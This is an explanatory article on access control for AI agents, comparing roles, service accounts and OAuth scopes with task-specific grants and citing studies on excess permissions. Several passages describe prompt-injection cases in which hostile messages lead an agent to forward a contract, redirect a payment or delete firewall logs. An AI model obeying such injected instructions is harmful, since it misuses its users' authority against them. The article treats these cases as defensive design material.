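# Fine-grained permissions for AI agents compared with role-based access

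## Roles, service accounts and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and calling tools. A tool call is a request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as reading a particular file or paying a particular invoice. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide whether each request is allowed. Organisations usually give an agent the kind of access they already give to staff and software. The agent gets a role, which is a named set of permissions for a job, or uses a service account, which is an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Either way, the agent has access to everything the job might require. The alternative is a grant, which is a set of permissions for one task, with limits on resources, arguments, time and use.

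### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a principal, meaning a person, program or agent whose requests the system allows or refuses. (Lampson's own word was "domain".) Each column belongs to a resource, and each cell lists the operations that this principal may perform on that resource. An invented accounts office might look like this:

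| | Invoice folder | Supplier list | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, add | read | prepare payment |
| Manager | read | read, change | approve payment |
| Reminder program | read | read | |

A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on a set of resources, so it may fill one cell or many. For example, a single permission can allow reading every file the finance department owns.

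Most cells in a real matrix are empty, and Lampson thought it impractical to store the whole grid. The filled cells can be stored by column, as access-control lists, or by row, as capabilities. With an access-control list, the bank account carries a list of the principals that may use it and what each may do, and the system compares the caller's identity with the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket. Presenting the ticket proves a principal's right to use the object named on it, so the system does not need to check the caller's identity.

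Access-control lists and capabilities hold the same information, but lists organize it by resource and capabilities organize it by holder. An auditor can find out who has access to the bank account by reading its access-control list. To find out everything the clerk can access, the auditor has to read the list on every resource in the firm, whereas with capabilities the auditor only has to check what the clerk holds. Someone about to deploy an agent usually wants to know everything that agent can access.

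Lampson also gave each entry in the matrix a "copy flag" that controls whether a principal may pass that access on. Without this control, nobody could stop an undebugged subordinate program from giving its access away. The same problem arises when one agent hands work to another.

### Role-based access control

In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed attaching permissions to jobs such as doctor, pharmacist or bank teller, and having an administrator decide who holds which job. The usual scheme outside the military at the time let users give others access to anything they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that this suits few employers, because the company or agency owns the information its staff work with. For example, a doctor who may prescribe drugs should not be able to pass that right to a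 nurse.

Their version has three rules. A person or program can carry out a transaction only if it has an active role, an administrator has authorised it for that role, and the transaction is on the role's list. A "transaction" here is an operation tied to particular data, which is more than a right to read or write. For example, a teller entering a deposit and an accounting supervisor entering a correction need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs, which write different entries to the log.

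All three rules are "only if" conditions, so holding the right role is necessary but may not be sufficient. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a trainee who has the supervisor role but may carry out only some of its transactions. A role used this way sets an upper limit, with narrower permissions granted within it, and can limit an agent's grants in the same way.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out a fuller model. It has users, roles, permissions and sessions. Administrators keep two lists of pairs, one matching users to roles and one matching permissions to roles, and nobody receives a permission directly. A session is one stretch of use in which a user switches on some of the roles they hold. If PA is the set of permission–role pairs, a session s carries

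permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

which is everything attached to any active role. A user with a powerful role can leave it switched off until the work calls for it.

A role can inherit permissions from another role. In a hospital, the physician role has all the permissions of the health-care provider role plus some of its own, and the primary-care physician role has all of those plus others. Formally, the hierarchy is a partial order, so two different roles cannot inherit from each other.

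Sandhu and colleagues use "constraints" for restrictions on what an administrator may set up, such as a maximum number of members for a role. (In a grant, a constraint is a condition on a call's arguments or circumstances, such as a maximum amount.) The best-known constraint in their sense is separation of duty, which, for example, stops one person from both starting and approving a payment, because that invites fraud. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static form, in which no one may hold both roles, from a dynamic form, in which one person may hold both but may not approve a payment they started. Enforcing the static form requires only a check on who holds which role, but for the dynamic form the system must also identify the individual who made each request.

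In their 1996 paper, Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being but allowed that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". They also set no lower limit on the size of a permission, which could cover a whole subnetwork or a single field of a single record, so roles need not be coarse. The model does not control the order of operations, such as the steps a purchase requisition goes through before anyone issues a purchase order. Sandhu and colleagues left that to a separate mechanism built on top of the model.

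### Why organisations adopted roles

The argument for roles was that they reduced administrative work. Suppose a firm has 500 staff and 300 permissions. Setting permissions person by person takes 150,000 yes-or-no decisions, and somebody has to revisit them whenever a person moves or a new system arrives. Setting them afresh for every task as well was impractical. With 20 roles, the firm makes 6,000 decisions about what each role includes and roughly 500 about who holds which role.

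Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found that the permissions in a role change slowly compared with its membership. A specialist can therefore define the roles once, and less technical staff can add and remove people. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this was "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high turnover. Roles are also easier to review than Unix groups. Sandhu and colleagues point out that anyone can quickly look up who belongs to a Unix group, but working out what the group may do generally means searching the whole file system. With a role, both should be about equally easy. According to NIST, a version of the model became an American industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004.

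Setting a role's permissions once for everyone who will hold it saves work, but the administrator has to include whatever any of them may ever need. A role therefore nearly always grants more access than the task at hand requires.

### Service accounts, scopes and tokens

A service account applies the same practice to software. A nightly backup program runs with no employee at the keyboard, so an administrator creates an identity for it, attaches permissions and leaves them in place. Several programs often share one account, which saves more work. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability", but when five programs share an account, the log records the account but not which program acted. Dynamic separation of duty also fails, because the system cannot tell whether the program approving a payment is the one that started it.

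OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without the person's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. If the user hands over a password, the printing service can use the whole account until the password changes. Changing it also shuts out every other service that uses it. Under OAuth, the user approves a request, and an authorization server issues the printing service an access token with a lifetime and one or more scopes. A scope is a permission named by a plain string. The server's operator decides what each string means, and each additional string widens the access. (OAuth's "authorization grant" is the credential that a program exchanges for a token, and is unrelated to a grant for a task.) Another variant, which suits service accounts,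 is for software acting on its own behalf or by prior arrangement. The program presents its own credentials, and no user approves anything at the time.

Scopes can be narrow, but in practice they tend to be broad. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion document on using tokens, includes an example scope that names one television channel and a set of film ratings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes the scopes in current agent standards as coarse-grained, including those in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

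Jones and Hardt describe bearer tokens, which anyone who holds one can use without proving possession of a secret key. Their sample token expires after 3,600 seconds. A bearer token resembles a capability in that the server checks the token and not the identity of whoever presents it. But a token can cover more than a capability in the old sense, which names one object. A token with the scope "read mail", for example, gives access to the whole mailbox. If a token leaks, the thief can access everything in its scope until it expires or somebody revokes it.

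### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection systems, and two of them recur throughout later work on agent permissions. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The principle of complete mediation states, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Stored results of earlier checks are therefore suspect, and a system that uses them must update them whenever someone's authority changes.

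A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted operations tends to block someone, who complains, while an error in a list of forbidden operations tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal.

Much of the disagreement over roles and grants is about what "job" means in the definition of least privilege. Ferraiolo and Kuhn took it to mean a person's duties, so they called for identifying the user's job, finding the minimum set of privileges it requires, and restricting the user to those. A well-designed role satisfies the principle on that reading, which was the only practical one for people. If the job is instead a single piece of work, such as paying one invoice on one afternoon, a role for the whole accounts office grants far more access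 than the principle allows.

### What an agent changes

A conventional program makes only the calls its programmers wrote. Its service account may permit far more, but the extra permissions go unused unless someone breaks in or changes the code. An agent chooses its calls as it runs, so it may use any permission it holds. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to another service, and permission to read a record need not include permission to disclose it. Because both routes produce the report, completing the task is weak evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

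An agent's plan is also incomplete when someone has to set its rights. An agent asked to find out why a customer was charged twice may learn which system holds the answer only after looking in two others. The choice of tools is large and growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Sessions do not help much, because in the base model of Sandhu and colleagues the user decides which roles to switch on, so an agent acting as the user would decide how much power it has.

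The third difference is that text can steer an agent. The underlying problem is known in older literature as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had a special licence to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and let it overwrite the billing records.

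Each program had done what its programmers intended. The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was capabilities. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, the user would supply one for the output file, and a user with no ticket for the billing file could not get the compiler to access it.

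Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads steer it away from its task, puts the agent in the compiler's position. Suppose an agent with permission to read and send mail is summarising the morning's email, and one message tells it to forward the latest contract to an outside address. If the agent complies, the mail server receives a valid token for a permitted operation and has no reason to refuse. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. They add that an action may involve four different parties: the one that chooses it, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

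Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. It worked for the compiler because the compiler's code fixed which ticket went with which file. In an agent, the model makes that choice after reading the hostile message, and it may hold valid tickets both for the contract and for sending mail. Zhou and Zhang propose separating information from authority. A document may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither may approve sending the report to anyone else. A role can't express this distinction, because the agent is the same principal whether its user or a stranger's email prompted the call.

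The last change makes fine-grained access easier, because an agent's task usually arrives as text before the first tool call, and software can process that text. An employee's tasks come from meetings, habit and conversations, and no administrator in 1992 could have turned each one into a list of permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this for agents. Conseca derives a policy from context that someone has designated as trusted, and MiniScope selects permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes. Such automation weakens the main argument for setting rights by job, which was that setting them by task took too much work. The resulting policy can still be wrong, since the software may drop a restriction the user intended. If messages the agent reads during the task can also affect the policy, an attacker can change the agent's permissions by sending it an email.

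## Deciding whether a role is enough

Software can turn an agent's task into a list of permissions, but somebody has to build that software, check its output and deal with the tasks it gets wrong. A role avoids that work but gives the agent permissions it doesn't need for the task at hand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the agent's tasks differ and how much damage the agent could do with the extra permissions.

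### The case for roles

An organisation with 20 roles can review all of them, however many tasks its agents carry out. If every task has its own grant, an agent that handles 500 tasks a day needs 500 grants a day, which is more than reviewers will read. They would have to audit the process that writes the grants instead, which is a less familiar kind of audit.

Auditors already know roles well. Route Fifty (2011) reported on a study of role-based access by the research institute RTI. In IT-intensive industries, roles governed about 12% of users' permissions in 2004 and more than half by 2010. Over 80% of respondents said roles made managing their access policies more efficient, and the main economic benefit came from maintaining and certifying those policies. According to NIST, RTI estimated that NIST's research on roles had saved industry $1.1 billion. The study predates AI agents, so it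 provides evidence about administrative cost but little about how well a role contains an agent.

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends much narrower roles than a job title would suggest. Each agent gets its own identity and a named owner, and each role covers a small unit of work, such as creating a draft ticket. Finding a problem and fixing it require separate roles. The agent holds a minimal role most of the time, gets a stronger one for a limited period when a workflow needs it, and automatically returns to the minimal one afterwards. Its identity stays the same throughout, so the owner can review, suspend or retire it like any other account.

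Microsoft also describes how roles can give an agent too much access. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job seems to be read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the issues it finds, grants broader access than intended, and never revisits the decision. Several roles that are reasonable on their own can also be dangerous together, for example when one agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Microsoft therefore recommends regular access reviews and tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions.

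The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend both role-based identity management and limiting permissions to the minimum scope for approved tasks (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). They warn that static role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, especially when a system checks permissions only once, at start-up.

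### Roles that limit arguments

Roles can include some of the limits that people associate with task grants. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls more than 20 agents working on a cloud provider's network. Each team that owns a tool writes the roles for it, and a role can restrict the values an agent passes to the tool. One sample role lets an agent update the network's configuration unless the environment's name begins with "prod-". Another limits queries to three named datacentres.

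A request has to pass five layers of checks. They cover access to the platform, the tool, the function, the argument values and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is under way. The system also combines the agent's rights with those of the person it works for:

effective access = user's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ limits of the current context

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a request goes through only if all three allow it. An administrator still writes the role in advance, but the context supplies limits that change from task to task, so the design already works partly like a task grant.

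Over eight months in production, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes. The system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts that it detected and refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Most refusals came from the argument checks, which suggests that roles listing only tools and functions would have allowed many of those requests. However, the agents couldn't write to the core platform or to network devices, and had to hand such changes to playbooks, fixed scripts that engineers have reviewed and tested. A harmful write would not have counted as unauthorised if the policy allowed it. The study also had no comparison group with plain roles.

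Administering the policies took modest effort. After tool teams took over their own policies, the median time to change one fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. The main technical weakness is that the argument limits are text patterns. A pattern can exclude names that start with "prod-", but it can't check whether a change makes sense for the incident the agent is working on.

### How much a role leaves open

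*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With an ordinary broad token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would fit that task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks is too broad for each of them.

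Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this gap at an invented company with six departments. The data come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). A language model wrote 600 requests that employees might make, and a separate model call labelled each one with the permissions it needed. Most requests needed between two and four of the fifteen possible permissions, which included reading a database and sending external email.

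Noyan compared two ways of narrowing access. The first was a role ceiling, an upper limit on permissions for each department. The second was a classifier, a small language model that predicted which permissions each request needed. The classifier was trained on 500 requests and tested on the other 100. When Noyan used both, the agent received a permission only if the ceiling allowed it and the classifier predicted it.

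Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, with 3 for each of the four most dangerous, 2 for each of eight others and 1 for each of the three safest. Granting every permission therefore scores 31 points per task (4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1), and the main measure is the percentage of those points that a method removes.

| Method | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
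| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

For an organisation that already uses roles, the second method is best compared with the ceiling alone rather than with granting everything. The ceiling left 22.35 points of permissions per task, and adding the classifier cut that by 78%, to 4.85. But nearly a quarter of tasks would have failed or stopped to ask for more access. With only 100 test requests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 32%.

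The measure also rewards removing permissions that the task needs, a serious flaw that Noyan acknowledges. Suppose an agent has to compare an uploaded spreadsheet with figures in a database. It needs to read the upload (weight 1) and the database (weight 3). A perfect grant removes the other 27 points and scores 27/31, or 87%. A grant that also removes access to the database scores 30/31, or 97%, although the agent can no longer do the job.

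This affected the real results. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, and the whole gain came from two tasks where the ceiling removed a permission the task required. A system that refused everything would have scored 100%, while the published figures imply that perfect grants would have scored at most about 86%. The combined system's 84.4% is therefore close to the best legitimate score.

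*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two sounder measures. They are the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm, and the share of needed calls that it allows. When these measures are applied to permissions in the spreadsheet example, both grants score a perfect 0% on the first, but the grant without the database drops from 100% to 50% on the second. Neither number means much alone, because a defence can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every call or on the second by allowing every call.

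Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the classifier to block requests: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the fifteen. The classifier failed to meet the standard at all six settings Noyan tried. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a needed permission, and the strictest had a precision of 0.941 but left 27% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, left only 11% without one at its usual setting, but its precision was 0.842.

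Permissions to read the database, email and the internal wiki made up 58% of the excess permissions. When the excess was weighted by risk, reading the database alone accounted for 34% of it. The `database_read` permission covers both harmless figures and customers' personal details, so a classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than a better classifier. That is plausible for excess permissions, but the missing permissions were spread almost evenly across twelve types, so finer permissions alone may not fix them.

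All of this evidence comes from one synthetic company. A single reviewer checked the labels on 60 of the 600 requests, and the training and test requests came from the same six departments. Every request was legitimate, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when an attacker influences the request the classifier reads.

### Rules against pairs of permissions

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read a database and also make web requests can send the data out of the company. Noyan tested three rules that remove one permission when a risky pair occurs:

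- An agent that can read the database may not make web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read the database may not send external email, except in four departments whose work requires it.
- An agent that can read uploaded files may not make web requests, with no exceptions.

The rules made no difference to the combined system, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. But when Noyan removed the departments' exemptions from the two database rules, the share of tasks missing a needed permission rose from 23% to 28%.

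Noyan then tested the rules alone, as a fallback in case an attacker got around the classifier. The rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and left the other three departments' unchanged. They blocked 9 of Engineering's 150 legitimate tasks, 20 of Security's 90, and 28 of Data and Analytics' 90. Of those 57 tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. For example, every department's role allowed reading uploaded files, so the third rule removed web access from analysts who had no uploaded file to read.

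A rule against combining two permissions works badly on a broad role, which is likely to contain both whether or not the task uses them. Noyan proposes applying such rules as the agent works and refusing the second permission only after the agent has used the first. That should avoid nearly all the wrongful blocks, but Noyan didn't test it.

### Excess rights in deployed software

Real systems also grant accounts far more permissions than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Neither study was about AI agents, but agents use the same platforms and often the same accounts.

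In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found more than 8,000 third-party apps for Microsoft 365 but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. An administrator may not be able to see what one of the other apps will have access to before approving it.

The researchers grouped the apps by purpose and looked for unusual permissions within each group. Three detection methods all flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could change the calendar of every user in the organisation. The project management app monday.com requested permission to read and change how every user logs in. Officely, a desk-booking tool, could delete any chat message in the organisation.

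The 13% are apps with unusual permissions, not necessarily excessive ones. Two of the flagged apps stood out because they used narrow permissions limited to particular teams or chats, which few other apps do. The method also misses excessive permissions that are common to a whole group of apps. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and counted six as excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps clearly support that judgement for only four. They examined what the apps could do, not what they did. The study's firmest finding is that some ordinary products have organisation-wide permissions that their stated purpose doesn't seem to require.

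Excess permissions cause harm only when used, and prompt injection can make an agent use them. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad and task-specific policies on a small language model as it read hostile instructions. The attack success rate was higher under the broad policy, by 58 percentage points in one version of the experiment and 33 in another. The test was too small to show how much the narrower policy reduced task completion, and researchers wrote that policy's limits by hand, already knowing the correct scope. The experiment therefore shows that a well-scoped policy can prevent some attacks if someone is able to write one.

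### The role as a ceiling

An organisation can keep its roles and add task grants underneath them. The footprint of a role or grant is the set of all operations its holder could perform. With the role as a ceiling, the agent can perform only the operations in both footprints:

footprint of the session = footprint of the role ∩ footprint of the task grant

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, already supports this. A program can take on a role for one session and attach a session policy that narrows the role's permissions for that session. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can read, add and delete files in a storage area, and a session policy that allows only reading and adding, so the session can't delete anything. A session policy can't add permissions that the role lacks.

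According to AWS, a session policy can't exceed 2,048 characters, so a grant that names many individual files may not fit. A storage area may also have its own policy listing who can use it, and AWS warns that for some types of principal, that policy can allow a request that the session policy didn't. Anyone relying on the intersection to limit access has to check those policies as well.

Because a role's ceiling and the grant fail in different ways, the ceiling still limits the damage when the grant is too broad, whether by mistake or because an attacker influenced the task description. In Noyan's experiment, the ceiling hardly improved on a working classifier, but if an attacker had fooled the classifier completely, the ceiling would have limited the agent to about 22 points of permissions instead of 31.

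If the ceiling is too narrow, no grant can make up for it. Noyan first drew up the departments' ceilings from the company's written policy and found 46 plausible requests that needed permissions outside them. For instance, three departments that regularly received external email had no permission to read it. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy elsewhere and generated the requests again, which left three violations. A ceiling should therefore cover every legitimate task, including the rare ones, and the grant should narrow access from there.

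An employee's own role usually gives too much access to an agent working on the employee's behalf. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," as MeriTalk (2026) reported. The system that Malik and colleagues describe gives the agent a separate role and permits only what both that role and the user's permissions allow. A senior engineer's agent is therefore still limited to its own role, and a junior employee can't use a powerful agent to get around their own limits.

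### A decision procedure

The first step is to list the kinds of task the agent performs and the access each one needs. If they all need nearly the same access, a task grant would mostly repeat the role, as with an agent that reads the same invoice folder every morning and drafts payment reminders. If there are a few distinct kinds of task, a separate role for each may be enough, as Microsoft suggests. Separate roles stop working when tasks differ by customer, account or repository, because the number of roles grows with every distinction.

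The list should include resources and arguments as well as operations. Sharma and colleagues describe a banking agent that has to raise the user's standing order for rent. A hostile message contains an instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a role that allows changes to standing orders can't permit one and block the other, even if the agent does nothing else.

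The next step is to consider, for each kind of task, what a misdirected agent could do with the permissions in the role that the task doesn't use. Sharma and colleagues rate harm by whether an action can be undone and whether it affects other people or money. A reversible read that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but this approach is more useful than counting permissions. A read isn't always reversible, because if the agent can also send data out, it could leak private data, and a leak can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of an unneeded permission that was overlooked. An agent that installs security patches has broad write access, and a malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions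 allow it.

A role is enough if the tasks are alike or the spare permissions could do little harm. It can include fixed limits on arguments, and it needs review whenever the agent's work changes. If most of the danger comes from one or two permissions, such as deleting records, an administrator can take them out of the everyday role and grant them briefly when a task requires them. This removes most of the risk without a classifier.

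If the tasks vary and an agent could do serious harm with permissions it doesn't need, the role should serve as a ceiling, and the agent should get only the permissions that both the role and a grant for the current task allow. Noyan suggests a trial period in which the agent keeps its full role while the system records every call that the narrower grant would have refused. The trial adds no protection, but the organisation learns how often the grants would interrupt legitimate work. An interruption rate like the 23% in Noyan's test might be tolerable when an employee is present to approve the missing permission, but an agent working overnight would stop.

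For some tasks, like finding out why a customer was charged twice, the permissions an agent needs become clear only as it works. A grant broad enough to let it finish the investigation would cover almost as much as the whole role. Some permissions can still be removed at the start. Noyan points out that an agent debugging software rarely needs to post messages to the company's chat. The role can cover whatever the agent might need to read, and separate grants can cover any changes it makes after finding the cause.

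## Writing a grant: operation, resource, constraints and expiry

Suppose an AI support agent needs to refund a customer whom a shop charged twice. The agent's role let it find the duplicate charge, but the refund needs its own grant. An employee decides that the agent may refund order 4417, once, for at most $80, before 18:00 on Friday. Software needs a more exact version of that sentence than a colleague would, and each part is easy to get slightly wrong.

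### The parts of a grant

A grant for a single operation has six parts:

grant = (principal, operation, resources, condition, time window, limit)

The principal is the agent that may act, the operation is the action it may take, and the resources are the things it may act on. The condition is a test that the call's arguments must pass. The time window has a start and an end, and the limit caps the number of uses, the total amount or both. If a task needs several operations, its grant is a list of entries, each with these six parts.

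The enforcement point is the component that checks a request before it takes effect. It allows a request only if at least one entry meets all of these requirements:

- The request comes from the entry's principal.
- The request is for the entry's operation.
- The resource belongs to the entry's set.
- The arguments satisfy the condition.
- The time falls inside the window.
- This request, added to earlier ones, stays within the limit.

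The enforcement point refuses a request unless a single entry meets every requirement. An entry for refunding order 4417 and another for reading order 4418 don't together permit refunding order 4418. Checking the limit also requires a record of past requests. The enforcement point has to check and update that record in one step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass before the count changes.

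Some policy languages support prohibitions as well as permissions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, applies both to agents' tools. Cedar refuses any request that matches a "forbid" rule, and allows other requests only if they match a "permit" rule. Prohibitions are useful for limits that should hold whatever grants people write later, such as a ban on refunding orders under fraud investigation. Cedar also returns a list of the rules that decided each request. After a refusal, an empty list means that nobody had permitted the request, while a "forbid" rule on the list means that somebody had prohibited it.

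### One refund, written three ways

The shop could give the agent a customer-service role, an OAuth token with a refund scope, or a full grant. Suppose the token is valid from 17:30 to 18:30 on Friday.

| Part | Role | Scope | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | any agent with the role | anyone holding the token | this support agent |
| Operation | refund, cancel, change address | refund | refund |
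| Resources | all orders | all orders | order 4417 |
| Condition | none | none | more than $0, at most $80 |
| Time window | until someone removes the role | Friday 17:30 to 18:30 | before Friday 18:00 |
| Limit | none | none | one refund |

The agent then makes five requests, and the refund service has no checks of its own:

| Request on Friday | Role | Scope | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:32, refund order 4471 by $75 | allow | allow | refuse: wrong order |
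| 17:34, refund order 4417 by $95 | allow | allow | refuse: over $80 |
| 17:35, refund order 4417 by $75 | allow | allow | allow |
| 17:36, refund order 4417 by $5 | allow | allow | refuse: already used |
| 18:40, refund order 4417 by $75 | allow | refuse: token expired | refuse: too late and already used |

The shop pays out $325 under the role, $250 under the scope and $75 under the grant. The scope blocked the last request only because of when the token was issued, and would have allowed the same refund at 18:10. A grant for "one refund of at most $80" does not allow the $5 refund, but a grant for "$80 in total" would have, because the refund would have brought the total to exactly $80.

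*Compromise Is Not Consequence* measured how much harm a grant prevents if it limits only operations and resources. In its main experiment, five small language models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The software recorded the request each model made after reading a hostile message, then submitted the same request under a broad token and under narrower grants. Of 6,374 valid requests, 1,649 did harm under the broad token, with rates from 8.9% to 37.8% depending on the model. None did harm under the narrower grants, which also refused no legitimate request.

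The zero is unsurprising because the attacks involved operations or resources outside the hand-written grants. The experiment didn't include attacks that keep the operation and resource but change an amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls that changed a payment's amount or recipient, and permissions that specified only the operation allowed all of them. A grant for payments therefore also needs a condition on the arguments.

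### AC4A: subtracting what an agent holds from what it needs

Order 4417 is a single item, so it is simple to check whether a request concerns it. Other resources contain smaller ones. Permission to read June's calendar should cover 12 June, and reading the whole summer's calendar may require several permissions combined. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that handles such cases.

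A permission in AC4A pairs one resource path with one action. The application lists its actions, such as read, write and create, and arranges its data as a tree. A calendar's tree might run from year to month to day, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every day in June 2026. A question mark is a wildcard, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers January in every year.

When the agent calls a tool, AC4A intercepts the call and runs a "permission function" supplied by the application. This function takes the name of the call and its arguments, and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A then compares them with the permissions the agent holds. For this it uses another function from the application, `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, which returns the part of the need that a held permission leaves uncovered. The check works like this:

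```
for each action the call needs:
    remaining = the resources needed for that action
    for each permission held for the same action:
        subtract it from every item in remaining
    if anything remains: refuse
allow
```

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the check on a calendar, starting with no permissions:

| Call | Needed | Held | Remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find free time in June | read June | nothing | June | refuse |
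| the same, after the user grants June | read June | read June | nothing | allow |
| find free time in July | read July | read June | July | refuse |
| add an event on 29 June | create on 29 June | read June | 29 June | refuse |

Creating the event on 29 June fails, even though the date is in June, because AC4A checks each action separately and the agent has no create permission. A call that reads both June and July would succeed if the agent had a separate read permission for each month, because subtracting both permissions from what the call requires would leave nothing.

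AC4A treats names and dates as plain text, so a permission for a nonexistent month, such as "Marchuary", is harmless because no call needs it. Because AC4A has no built-in model of calendars, the application has to supply the tree, the actions, the permission function and `resource_difference`, and AC4A is only as reliable as these are.

`resource_difference` doesn't have to be exact. If an agent needs three tags and holds permission for the first, an exact function returns the other two, while a conservative one may return all three. Both are safe as long as

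Need \ Have ⊆ resource_difference(Need, Have) ⊆ Need

where Need \ Have is everything in the need that the held permission doesn't cover, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half provides the safety. It means that the subtraction never drops an uncovered resource, so if nothing remains at the end, the agent's permissions must cover the whole need. Returning too much can only lead to extra refusals. For instance, an agent might hold thirty separate permissions, one for each day in June. A simple function that only recognises a day as part of a month would still refuse a request to read "June", because no single day covers it.

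Sharma and Grossman state only the right-hand half as the condition for safety, and it isn't enough. A function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and every call would go through. The check is also unsafe if the function rounds up what a permission covers, although they write that it stays safe. If the function rounded permission for 1–20 June up to the whole month, the agent could read 25 June without permission.

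The permission function can safely require more than a call needs. If a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February, the function can require permission for all of January and February. If it requires permission for January alone, AC4A checks only January and the agent also sees half of February. Such mistakes are easy to make. Sharma and Grossman's sample function for a calendar chooses the action by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the call's name, and defaults to "read" if it finds none. The name `delete_event` contains none of those words, so an agent with read permission could use that call.

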